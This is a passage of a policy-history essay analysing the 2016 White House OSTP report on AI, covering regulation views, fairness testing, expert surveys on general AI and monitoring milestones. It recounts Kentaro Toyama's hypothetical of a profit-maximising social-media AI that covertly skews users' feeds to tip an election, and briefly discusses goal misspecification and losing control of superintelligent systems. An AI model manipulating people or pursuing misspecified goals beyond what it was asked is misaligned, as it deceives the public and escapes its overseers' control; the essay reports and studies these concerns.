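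Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo made the same objection more carefully. They blamed much of the public's fear on the word "autonomous", which suggests free will. An autonomous vacuum cleaner may take a route that nobody predicted, but it will not climb the walls, because neither its program nor its motors allow that. They also criticized "sociotechnical blindness", which means talking about AI as if it developed by itself and forgetting the people who decide what to build and where to use it. This correction is useful, and it applies equally to biased software. But the limits on a vacuum cleaner are reassuring because it can do so little. A system that can write software or move money may do great harm without exceeding its programming.

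The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not speak as though the risk were known to exist. It wanted "fanciful doomsday scenarios" kept to science fiction and school debates. The lack of a number doesn't show that the risk is small, though it is a problem for an agency that must decide how much to spend. The center also cited OpenAI as evidence that the private sector was already dealing with such questions, but OpenAI was asking the government for help with them.

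Castro and New (2016) called warnings about extinction and warnings about economic and social harm "alarmist narratives" in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, which they wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. The Association for Computing Machinery's group on AI was more even-handed. It wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive, but that exaggerated optimism could also do harm by encouraging people to use AI where it wasn't good enough. The group based its view partly on AI working well only in specialised domains, which was true in 2016 but no longer is.

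### Did respondents oppose broad regulation?

The AI subcommittee concluded in the October report that respondents generally thought broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable at that time. Soares agreed, and his view carries some weight because he believed AI could be extremely dangerous. David Colleen, who ran a company that made conversational software, thought existing law was adequate. Wilson Engel, a consultant in Arizona, wanted as little oversight as possible so that products would reach the market sooner.

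But the file that OSTP released also contains a good many requests for binding rules or outside checks:

| Respondent | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Kentaro Toyama, University of Michigan | Licences and government oversight for high-risk computing systems, with stiff penalties for unauthorised use |
| Manuel Beltran, Boeing | Licences for AI systems, similar to those for human drivers |
| William Branch, a Leidos employee writing for himself | An off switch, and vetting by an independent organisation |
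| Victor Duckarmenn, who gave a US Air Force affiliation | Regulation of AI as a public utility, and criminal penalties for some uses |
| Chris Niccolls, a blogger | A regulatory framework, partly to get driverless cars on the road sooner |
| Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman, MIT | No use of autonomous systems that affect people's welfare unless the systems can explain their decisions |

Winston and Sussman's condition would have excluded many of the most successful systems of the time from important decisions because, as they pointed out, deep learning produces only a set of numerical weights and no coherent story. They did not say whether they wanted a law or a professional norm.

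Toyama went furthest, and his reasons combined AI risk researchers' concern about badly chosen goals with AI ethics researchers' concern about companies having too much power over the public. He imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI has one goal, to maximise profit. The system finds that profits are 0.6% higher when a certain party holds the presidency, and that users who lean towards the other party become slightly more likely to switch if they see more posts from friends who support the first. So it adjusts what people see in five swing states and tips the election, though no one at the company has asked for this.

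Toyama wanted the rules to cover all computing systems, because he thought AI was too hard to define. He wanted to make it hard for the people responsible to escape claims of negligence, and to require some systems to record the reasons for every decision, like an aircraft's flight recorder. He expected industry to fight licensing "tooth and nail", but Boeing was asking for something similar. Beltran argued that nobody can prove a learning system will never do something wrong, so regulators should test it in many situations and license it based on its record. Boeing also wanted the agencies responsible for aviation, roads, workplaces and medicine to extend their existing rules and make them consistent.

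The subcommittee's conclusion is reasonable if "broad regulation" means one set of rules for all AI, since few respondents besides Toyama asked for that. It poorly describes respondents such as Beltran and Branch, who wanted new checks on particular systems before anyone relied on them. OSTP had asked only about the "legal and governance implications" of AI, not whether the government should regulate it. Most of the first 90 respondents took no position on regulation.

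## What the October report said about fairness and safety in current systems

The AI subcommittee's report came out on 12 October 2016, under a covering letter from John Holdren and Megan Smith. The National Science and Technology Council published the research plan, its strategy for federal spending on AI research, on the same day. The report has 39 pages of main text, which explain how AI works and then go through what the government might do with it or about it. The 23 recommendations cover a lot of ground:

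| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Using AI for public benefit | 1–2 |
| AI inside federal agencies | 3–4 |
| Regulation, mostly of cars and aircraft | 5–9 |
| Monitoring progress in AI | 10–12 |
| Research funding and the AI workforce | 13–14 |
| Jobs and the economy | 15 |
| Fairness, safety and governance | 16–19 |
| International relations, cybersecurity and weapons | 20–23 |

The subcommittee wanted regulators to weigh the risks that AI removes from a product against the risks it adds, and then to check whether existing rules already covered them. If new rules would raise costs or slow useful inventions, it wanted officials to look for cheaper rules that protected people equally well. It did not propose a general law on AI.

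The chapter "Fairness, Safety, and Governance" is five pages long. About half covers "Justice, Fairness, and Accountability" and half covers "Safety and Control". Despite the title, it has no separate part on governance.

### Why the subcommittee put fairness and safety together

The chapter's main claim is that fairness and safety are related "at a technical level". A bank needs to know that its loan software won't turn down reliable applicants from one ethnic group, just as a carmaker needs to know that its braking software won't miss a pedestrian in the rain. Both want to prevent unintended behaviour, and both need evidence that would give other people "justified confidence" in the system. The report's opening summary mentions only unintended failures, but the chapter also briefly mentions intentional discrimination.

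This claim rests on how machine learning works. A developer divides past data into a training set and a test set, and chooses a model with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of millions. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model fits the training set well. The developer then runs the model on the test set to see how well it handles cases outside the training set. As with Mike Wagner's pedestrians in Pittsburgh, nobody writes down the rule the model ends up using.

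The subcommittee used this to correct what it called a common misconception, that algorithms always do what their designers choose, which would mean that an algorithm is biased only when its designers are. The subcommittee accepted that a developer can build a biased system on purpose, and that unconscious prejudice can make people careless about preventing bias. But it argued that well-meaning developers can also produce biased results, because they may not understand their own system well enough to foresee them. Accidents can happen for the same reason.

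### Hardt's false names

The subcommittee illustrated how this happens with an example from the fairness researcher Moritz Hardt. Some online services require real names and use a model to detect false ones. People who make up a name often choose a fanciful one, so the model may learn that a unique first name is probably false.

The subcommittee gave no figures, but it is easy to invent some. Suppose 9,900 genuine users belong to the majority population and draw evenly from 500 first names. Each name has about 20 holders, so practically none is unique. Another 100 genuine users belong to an ethnic minority and draw evenly from 500 different names. A minority user's name is unique if none of the other 99 has the same one, and the chance of that is:

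(499/500)^99 ≈ 0.82

There are also 200 false accounts, each with a name of its own. The rule flags every account with a unique first name.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority users | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority users | 100 | about 82 | about 82 (82%) |
| False accounts | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 10,200 | about 282 | about 82 (0.8%) |

The rule catches every false account and is about 99.2% accurate overall, but it flags about 82% of the minority users. The service might refuse to let these people sign up, or cancel their accounts without warning. A developer who checked 500 random accounts would expect to find about four mistakes, and would probably be pleased. But 99.2% is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that flagged nobody would still be right 98% of the time.

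The harm in this example comes from the small size of the minority group. Nobody is prejudiced, the data match the population, and the rule treats all names alike. If 1,000 minority users shared the same 500 names, the rule would flag about 14% of them, and with 2,000 users it would flag fewer than 2%.

Hardt also explained that models usually improve with more examples, so they often make better predictions about a large group than a small one. Hanna Wallach, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, used the false-name example in a 2014 talk excerpted in The Living Library's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. She criticized the usual aim of "good performance on average", and the invented figures show why. An overall error rate of 0.8% can seem harmless even if most of the errors fall on a small group.

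### The photo captions and Andrew Moore's tests

The subcommittee's real example was a photo-captioning program that labeled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla". The subcommittee didn't name the company, but the program was Google's, and Dario Amodei also talked about the failure in 2016. Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, had found it in June 2015, when Google Photos filed pictures of Alciné and a friend, both black, under "gorillas".

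According to the National Science and Technology Council, the developers had tested the program and found it accurate on a high percentage of all photos. Errors were rare, but the model did not represent race or the history that made this error much worse than calling a dog a cat. The subcommittee thought the developers could have prevented it by testing specifically how the program labelled human faces and asking people who would recognise an unacceptable caption to review the results.

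The argument for this kind of testing came from the safety workshop. Andrew Moore said there that AI algorithms were so opaque that extensive testing was the best available way to prevent unintended outcomes, and that developers should make a long list of bad things that could happen and write specialised tests to rule out each one. Carnegie Mellon University lists Moore in the same Monday session as Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. The subcommittee nevertheless put Moore's argument in its pages on fairness, immediately before the gorilla captions. It also cited a method by Anupam Datta, who spoke in Pittsburgh the day after Moore, as a way to test for bias.

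Moore's approach works well on Hardt's example. A developer whose list includes "flags genuine users from a small ethnic group" could check ten minority accounts and would expect to find eight mistakes. But the approach only works if someone thinks to list the problem, and Google's developers evidently did not think of the caption that Alciné found. The subcommittee came close to this point elsewhere in the report, when it described public comments arguing that a more varied group of developers would be less likely to build biased algorithms. It noted that women made up only 13.7% of participants at a leading AI conference in 2015. But it treated this as a matter for its workforce chapter, and recommendation 14 asked for a study of how to increase the size, quality and diversity of the AI workforce.

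A developer can find a bad outcome without knowing how to fix it. Google apologised to Alciné and stopped Google Photos from using the label "gorilla" at all. Reporters who tested the software in 2018 and 2023 found that it still would not identify a gorilla.

### How much evidence is enough?

In the safety half of the chapter, the subcommittee described the problem as moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where it will encounter situations its designers did not expect. It quoted the list of five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in full, summed them up as the problem of giving machines common sense, and said researchers were making slow progress.

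A list of bad outcomes is less useful here, because the worst outcome may be one that nobody has listed. Serious accidents are also rare, so evidence about them takes a long time to collect. The subcommittee put the death rate on American roads at about one for every 100 million vehicle miles. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have about a 37% chance of covering 100 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance would prove very little. The chance would fall to about 5% at 300 million miles. Reports of near misses would help, and airlines already shared them, but the car industry had no comparable system. In Recommendation 7, the subcommittee asked the Department of Transportation to work with companies on sharing such data.

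Fairness and safety may need the same kind of evidence but in very different amounts. Ten accounts are enough to expose the false-name rule once someone suspects it, while hundreds of millions of miles may not be enough to show whether a car is safe. This is partly because unfair systems often repeat the same mistake with the same people. It suggests that this sort of unfairness is often easier to check for than safety, and that an agency has less excuse for not checking.

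The subcommittee set a higher standard for safety than for fairness. It wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if developers cannot reach justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. The pages on fairness set no such condition for deployment. On criminal justice, where the subcommittee thought the data were scarce and poor, it said only that people using AI should know the limits of the data.

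### The remedies

The subcommittee described several ways to check a complicated algorithm. People can test it "in the wild" by giving it real situations and watching what it does. In black-box testing, they give it made-up inputs without needing to see inside, as Datta and his colleagues had done with simulated web users. This allows many more experiments than real life does, including combinations of inputs that may rarely occur naturally.

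Black-box testing can also miss a problem. COMPAS did not use race as an input, so a tester could not have changed only a defendant's race and compared the scores. Such a test would not have revealed the different error rates for black and white defendants. To find them, the tester would have had to vary inputs correlated with race, or compare scores with what defendants later did, as ProPublica's reporters had done.

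A developer can publish some or all of a system's design so that analysts can rebuild it and examine parts that are hard to reach by testing. The subcommittee thought a company could sometimes publish enough for the public to judge the risk of bias while keeping the rest secret, but it did not say who would decide how much was enough.

The report also called for research on interpretability, which means making a model's decisions understandable to people. According to the report, a manager may be unable to explain why a candidate "felt right" because the information is missing. With a trained model, everything about the decision is available with mathematical precision, but there may be too much of it for anyone to interpret. People who can follow a model's reasoning can better question its assumptions.

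As another remedy, the subcommittee wanted every student of AI, computer science or data science to learn about ethics and security, but it sensibly added that students also need the technical skill to put good intentions into practice. For example, a developer who had taken an excellent ethics course could still release the false-name rule, unless the course had also taught them to measure errors separately for each group.

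The main remedy for safety problems was to make AI a more mature branch of engineering. The subcommittee used the computer scientist Mary Shaw's account, in which a field starts as a craft that talented amateurs practise by intuition, becomes a commercial trade with rules of thumb, and eventually acquires well-tested theory and trained professionals. Bridge-building has reached the last stage, while machine learning in 2016 was still "as much art as science".

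AI developers could learn from older fields how to build a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A similar case for fairness might require the operator of the name filter to show that it flags no more than 1% of genuine users in any group, list the groups checked and explain what happens to people flagged by mistake. The subcommittee did not propose this, although its claim that fairness and safety are related supports the idea.

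### Recommendations 16 to 19

The chapter produced four recommendations:

| No. | Who should act | What they should do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Federal agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals | Take "extra care" that the systems work and are fair, on the basis of evidence | Advice to agencies about their own systems |
| 17 | Federal agencies that pay for state and local governments to use such systems | Review the terms of their grants, so that the systems are transparent enough and come with evidence of fairness and effectiveness | Advice, but a grant condition would bind whoever took the money |
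| 18 | Schools and universities | Teach ethics, security, privacy and safety as part of AI and computing courses | An appeal, with no money attached |
| 19 | AI and safety professionals, and their societies | Keep working towards a mature field of AI safety engineering | An appeal, with no money attached |

Recommendation 16 is the clearest example of the report applying safety methods to fairness. It called for "verification and validation", the engineering terms for checking that a system meets its requirements and that the requirements are right, but it did not specify what fairness required. An agency using a risk score would have to choose between a score that means the same thing for everyone and equal error rates for each group, and the recommendation gave no guidance on that choice. It also set no deadline and did not call for outside review of the evidence.

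Recommendation 17 had the most potential, because state and local governments run most American courts, prisons and police forces, and many of them rely partly on federal grants. If the Justice Department made evidence of fairness a condition of a grant, a county that wanted the money would have to ask the software's seller for that evidence, and the seller would have a commercial reason to produce it. OSTP would not need a new law. But the recommendation was only that agencies review their grant terms, and it would not have affected a county that bought the software with its own money.

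None of the chapter's four recommendations was addressed to companies that make or sell AI, or to private employers, banks and landlords that use it. This is odd, because hiring was one of the chapter's examples. The subcommittee warned that a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions might favour people who resemble its existing staff, but made no recommendation about it. In other chapters it did make requests of industry, for instance in Recommendation 12, where it asked companies to keep the government informed about their progress in AI.

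The four recommendations were also easy to overlook. *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016), published the same day as the October report, highlighted five of the 23 recommendations for computing researchers. The five included open data, basic research and cybersecurity but none of the four on fairness and safety, even though numbers 18 and 19 were addressed to universities and professional societies. Hager already knew the subject, having led the report on the Washington workshop, which had taken biased algorithms seriously.

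### Unfairness that is not a malfunction

The comparison with safety fits the false names and the gorilla captions very well, because the developers would have been unhappy with both results and better tests would have helped them. It fits less well when a system does exactly what its owner wants.

Barocas and Selbst had already described such a case, in which the useful regularities that data mining discovers are really "preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality". The recruiting software in Megan Smith's May report, which marked down applicants who lived far from work, could be an example. If people who live nearby do stay longer, more testing would only confirm that the software works. Whether the company should be allowed to use it depends on what employers owe applicants.

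Felten probably knew this argument. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, described a "Princeton School" of researchers around him and presented Barocas and Selbst's paper as bringing that school together with another at New York University. But the chapter does not cite the paper, and its hiring example uses the simpler case, in which past decisions were biased.

COMPAS is difficult for the same reason. The subcommittee called such tools "apparently biased" and did not mention the reply Northpointe had published in July. By Northpointe's standard, the program worked as intended. Calling its error rates unintended behaviour assumes agreement on what the program should have done, which was in dispute.

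Some people object to a system whether or not it makes mistakes. A face recognition system that correctly identified everyone at a demonstration would pass any test of accuracy across groups, and protesters would have more reason to fear it than an inaccurate one. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* argued that communities should have a right to reject face recognition and software said to read emotions, and that public notice is not enough. In 2016 the subcommittee hardly discussed refusal. It cited a study by Upturn, the renamed firm of Robinson & Yu, which questioned whether some predictive policing tools were fair or even effective. Yet an earlier chapter of its report lists policing, bail, sentencing and parole among the things AI could improve, so the subcommittee was mainly interested in how to use AI well.

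The subcommittee claimed only that fairness and safety are related at a technical level. That claim holds up, but the four recommendations cover little beyond technical matters. Although the chapter reports the workshop speaker's comparison between AI and administrative agencies, no recommendation addresses due process or limits on what a system may decide.

### What AI Now had asked for

The omission is clearest with redress. Suppose the developer of the name filter follows Moore's advice and improves it until it flags only five of the 100 minority users. By the standards of recommendation 16, this is a great success. But those five people still cannot use the service, and they need someone to tell them why and a way to prove their names are real. Testing protects people as a group before a decision, so unless the system becomes perfect, some individuals will still need to appeal afterwards.

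Crawford, Whittaker and their colleagues had asked in *The AI Now Report* for research on notifying people about automated decisions and letting them contest errors. None of the October report's 23 recommendations mentions notice, appeals or redress. OSTP could have recommended that federal agencies offer an appeal whenever software helped to decide someone's benefits. Its lack of power can't explain the omission, since it recommended that universities teach ethics without being able to make them do so.

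The subcommittee also did not answer AI Now's request for legal protection. It recommended black-box testing but did not address the risk that outside researchers who tested a company's website this way might be breaking federal law. In practice, that left most testing to the company or people it had invited.

The two reports took nearly opposite approaches to community design. The AI Now report called for the people who would live with a system to help design it. The nearest equivalent in the October report is recommendation 1, which encouraged social justice organisations with little experience of technology to find AI researchers who could help them apply AI to their work. It treated these organisations as potential users of AI. It did not propose consulting them about systems such as a police department's software, though they might have had useful things to say about it or reasons for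 not wanting it.

The October report did match some of AI Now's other requests, calling for ethics teaching, a more diverse workforce and better evidence about how systems perform. The subcommittee may have arrived at these independently, since AI Now's report came out only on 22 September. The October report describes a federal policy on driverless cars from 20 September, so the subcommittee could still add material at about that time, but it would have known about the government's own policy in advance.

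AI ethics researchers did not reject the technical approach. AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) called for rigorous trials before a company releases an AI system, to make sure it would not amplify bias and error, and for monitoring afterwards. Moore could have agreed with that. But the institute asked this of companies and wanted them to publish their methods and results, so that outsiders could judge the evidence. Under recommendation 16, by contrast, the agency that wanted to use a system would also decide whether the evidence for it was good enough. The institute also called on the public agencies with the most power over people's lives to stop using "black box" systems.

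## What the October report said about superintelligence

The AI subcommittee kept superintelligence out of its chapter on fairness and safety. It discussed the subject in about a page of the report's introduction and in two pages on monitoring progress in AI, inside a chapter on research and the workforce. A later chapter opens by mentioning "the long-term challenges of AI" separately from fairness and safety. The subcommittee quoted the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in its safety pages. Dario Amodei had told the Pittsburgh workshop that long-term concerns were extreme versions of the same accidents, but someone who read only the safety pages would learn about the cleaning robot without learning that some researchers saw a link between such accidents and human extinction.

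### Three steps to "little impact"

The introduction begins with some people's prediction that a sufficiently intelligent system could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines are far ahead of humans. In the "dystopian vision" of this process, computers control critical systems and people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The National Science and Technology Council added that this story had long been common in science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It contrasted this vision with the view of "many researchers", who expected AI systems to operate safely as helpers and teammates.

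This account leaves out why the machines would do harm. Nick Bostrom argued that a very capable system would pursue a badly worded goal as effectively as a good one, and Nate Soares had made much the same point in his response to OSTP. Without that argument, the fear does sound like science fiction. The contrast with "many researchers" is also misleading, because AI risk researchers wanted safe and helpful machines too, and the two groups disagreed about how hard it would be to build them.

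The official verdict came from the NSTC's Committee on Technology, the subcommittee's parent body. Its argument has three steps:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified.
3. Long-term concerns should therefore "have little impact on current policy".

The first step can't support the conclusion alone, because a problem that takes 30 years to solve is urgent if it arrives in 30 years. Pension funds, for example, save for bills 30 years away. The second step almost could, because if the right policies really are the same, the date of General AI hardly matters.

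The committee justified the second step by arguing that the best way to prepare for speculative risks is to deal with the milder ones that already exist in security, privacy and safety. For instance, an agency that learns to test hospital software for unexpected failures will have people and methods it can use on stronger systems later. Amodei had given researchers similar advice in Pittsburgh.

### When the right policies differ

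A simple model shows what the second step requires. Suppose a research programme costs 1 unit and is worth 200 units if the fears about superintelligence are justified and nothing if they aren't. If p is the probability that they are justified, the average gain is 200p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/200, or 0.5%.

| Probability that the fears are justified | Average benefit | Gain after paying the cost |
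|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 20 | 19 |

An official would fund this programme if they knew the fears were justified and reject it if they knew the fears were baseless, so the right policy depends on the fears. Even an official who thinks they are 98% likely to be wrong should fund it. The committee's second step holds only if there is no such programme, meaning that everything worth doing about superintelligence is also worth doing for other reasons.

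That is plausible for some of the research. Work on reward hacking would improve ordinary products, so an agency could justify it without accepting any of the arguments in Bostrom's book. It is much less plausible for research on systems that rewrite their own software and might change their goals in the process. In 2016 no such system was capable enough to worry about, and the research had little other use.

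The figure of 200 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the research would be worth only 20, the threshold rises to 5%. The threshold also rises if the agency has other good uses for the money. If spending the same unit on testing software for bias would bring 5 units of benefit, then even with the original figure of 200, the agency should prefer superintelligence research only if p is above 2.5%. And an official who applies the rule mechanically can always justify some spending by imagining a terrible enough disaster, which is close to what the Niskanen Center was worried about. The model can't be used to decide how much to spend, but it does show that "little impact" doesn't follow from "probably wrong" and "far away". The committee needed to argue either that the probability was extremely small or that early research wouldn't help, and it argued neither.

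The word "almost" makes part of the argument defensible, because some policies the report supported make more sense if the fears might be justified. In the same paragraph, the committee supported "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", and it accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence. Elsewhere in the report, the subcommittee wanted the government to watch for signs of General AI. The paragraph ends by claiming only that long-term concerns should not be the "main driver" of AI policy, which is weaker than its opening claim. Few AI risk researchers would have objected to that in 2016, and Soares had advised against broad regulation.

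How fast to push AI forward is a larger policy question that "almost" does not comfortably cover. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The subcommittee wanted more, partly because research agencies reported that extra money would speed up progress, and Recommendation 13 asked the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research. Faster progress is mostly good news if the fears are baseless, but if they are justified, it could leave less time to learn how to control the result. Gordon Irlam had raised this problem in his response to OSTP when he asked the government to consider withholding money from some brain research, but the committee did not discuss it.

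### The evidence for "decades"

The report's statements about when General AI might arrive are not entirely consistent. In the covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or before about 2036. The introduction refers to a consensus among private-sector experts that General AI is at least decades away, but a footnote to that sentence gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now. Since 2030 was only 14 years away, at least some experts were outside the consensus.

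The same footnote contains a warning against optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early forecasts about automatic translation were also far too optimistic. The subcommittee thought it was a mistake to assume that a machine that did one task well could soon do everything. It had some grounds for this, since developers in 2016 still needed separate methods for most applications. The National Science and Technology Council described a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and General AI, and said that decades of attempts to reach General AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress.

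But experts had also underestimated progress in AI. The subcommittee itself reported that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised them. In one image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for humans. Another footnote cites a review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. It also cites a study of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put General AI about 20 years away. This record is as good a reason to distrust a confident statement that General AI won't arrive in 20 years as one that it will. Ten years later, the committee's forecast looked much weaker.

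### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The subcommittee's main statistical evidence was a survey by Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people, asking when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this "high-level machine intelligence" and avoided the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" because they thought those would put some researchers off. The subcommittee nevertheless reported the answers as forecasts of "human-level General AI".

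The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Müller and Bostrom also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run, with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" as the worst option.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
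| Participants at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Respondents from the conferences on general intelligence heavily influenced the overall date of 2040, since they supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes the survey on this point, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts and that people who try to build general intelligence may be inclined to expect it early.

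People who thought the subject was silly may also have ignored the email. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. They found no sign that the others who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to settle it. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

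Even with these faults, the survey conflicts with the covering letter. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 41% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2036. The same calculation for the most-cited authors, whose 10% date was 2024, gives about 28%. Both figures are too high to fit the letter's phrase "very unlikely". Different definitions could explain part of the gap, because a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person is easier to build than one that matches people at every cognitive task. The subcommittee called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" but did not explain why it cited them in one chapter and a much more confident forecast in the letter.

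It also left out the answers about harm. Respondents gave an average probability of 31% to a bad or extremely bad outcome. The subcommittee reported that half of them saw at least an even chance of General AI by 2040 and that most expected it eventually to surpass people, and stopped there. The estimates of harm are no more reliable than the dates. But they bear directly on whether the fears are likely enough to justify some spending, and even the Greek group's 6% is well above the 0.5% in the simple model. (The two figures aren't quite the same thing, since respondents were assuming that the machines would exist, and research might not prevent every catastrophe.)

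There was better evidence for the committee's view. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who spoke at the Seattle workshop, surveyed 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. This supports "decades", but it contradicts Müller and Bostrom's survey less than it seems to. Their respondents thought superintelligence might take up to 30 years to follow high-level machine intelligence, which would put it well after 2041, the end of Etzioni's 25-year range.

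*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a larger survey, with replies from 352 of the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Its much stricter definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2058, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The results came too late for the October report, but they suggest that the report described researchers' views fairly accurately. Its writers had heard little to contradict that description in Pittsburgh, where most of the audience was sceptical.

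### Would intelligence explode?

In another footnote, the subcommittee wrote that it was "far from certain" that explosive growth in machine intelligence beyond the human level was likely or even possible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep increasing gradually.

Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee, explained his own doubts after he left government. He wrote that a literal singularity requires the time needed to double machine intelligence to shrink towards zero. If the first doubling took 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5, there would be infinitely many doublings within 20 years. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he said he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this. In a later post for CITP, the technology policy centre at his university, Princeton, he found it "very plausible" that machine design would have diminishing returns, as in chess,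 where each improvement in play takes more computing than the last. He thought the burden of proof was on people who predicted an explosion.

Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents shared his doubts about speed. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence, but a 75% chance within 30 years. Among the most-cited authors, the medians were 5% and 50%.

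If machine intelligence grew slowly, Bostrom's case would be less urgent, but somebody would still have to control the machines. In the footnote's alternative, machine intelligence still passes the human level and keeps rising.

### Three kinds of milestone

Putting off the research can be sensible if the government will get a warning in time. Take the programme that costs 1 and is worth 200, and suppose the fears have a 2% chance of being justified. Paying now gains 3 on average. An official who waits pays only if a warning comes, and on average gains:

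0.02 × (200 − 1) × the probability of a timely warning

Waiting is better than paying now if that probability is above about 75%. If the fears have a 10% chance of being justified, the probability has to be above about 95%. These thresholds favor waiting, because they assume that there are no false alarms and that late research works as well as early research. The committee's advice on superintelligence therefore depends a good deal on the subcommittee's plans for monitoring.

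During the workshops and related meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was getting close. The answers were of three kinds:

| What to watch for | Example |
|---|---|
| One system handles broader and less structured tasks | A robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person |
| Separate methods merge | A single method that covers applications which used to need several |
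| Researchers solve a specific technical problem | Transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another faster |

As an example of transfer learning, the subcommittee imagined a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

The three answers imply different amounts of warning. A housecleaning robot needs dexterity as well as intelligence, so machines could match people at every cognitive task before anyone builds one. An official waiting for the robot would then get no warning. Transfer learning might arrive long before General AI or just before it, and the researchers didn't say which. Watching for all three is safer than choosing one, but the official would still have to decide what a partial success meant.

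Recommendation 10 asked the subcommittee itself to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and update the list of milestones as experts changed their minds. It also asked the subcommittee to "consider" reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 asked the government to watch for milestones in other countries, and Recommendation 12 asked companies to volunteer information about their progress and whether any milestones were likely soon. In 2016 universities and company laboratories published most basic AI research, but the subcommittee warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder.

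None of these recommendations specified what an agency should do when a milestone arrived. It might, for example, increase safety research or ask a company for evidence before the company trained a larger system. The subcommittee also suggested repeated expert surveys and prediction markets, in which people bet money on forecasts. These would help officials notice changes in opinion, but not decide how to respond.

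The subcommittee was to watch for a development decades away, but its charter was short. Slides published by the HPC User Forum, a group for users of high-performance computers, give the charter's term as 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017. Less than ten months remained when the report came out, though the NSTC could renew the charter.

### What the research plan added

The subcommittee had asked in June for a separate strategy on federal research spending, which became the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). A task force wrote it under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the intelligence research director who had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The third of the plan's seven strategies is about ethics, law and society, and the fourth is about safety and security.

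Early in the ethics strategy, the task force quoted the research priorities document that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which followed the Puerto Rico conference. According to the quoted passage, engineers who want systems to behave well must first decide what good behaviour means in each application. The part of the plan closest to AI ethics researchers' concerns drew on a document by AI risk researchers and their allies.

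One paragraph of that strategy, on fairness, calls for systems whose decisions people can examine for bias, and for research into how far engineers can design fairness in from the start. Most of the rest is about getting machines to follow ethical rules. In one proposed design, a hospital robot might have one program that plans its deliveries and a second that checks every action and blocks any that break a rule. Such research could be useful, but it doesn't help someone a lender has wrongly turned down, or settle whether the lender should use the software at all.

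The task force's safety strategy lists four reasons AI is hard to make safe: environments are complicated, systems that keep learning become hard to predict, people interact with them in different ways, and the goals in the program may not match what the programmer intended. The last, which the task force called "goal misspecification", is the step missing from the October report's account of superintelligence. A footnote to the strategy cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

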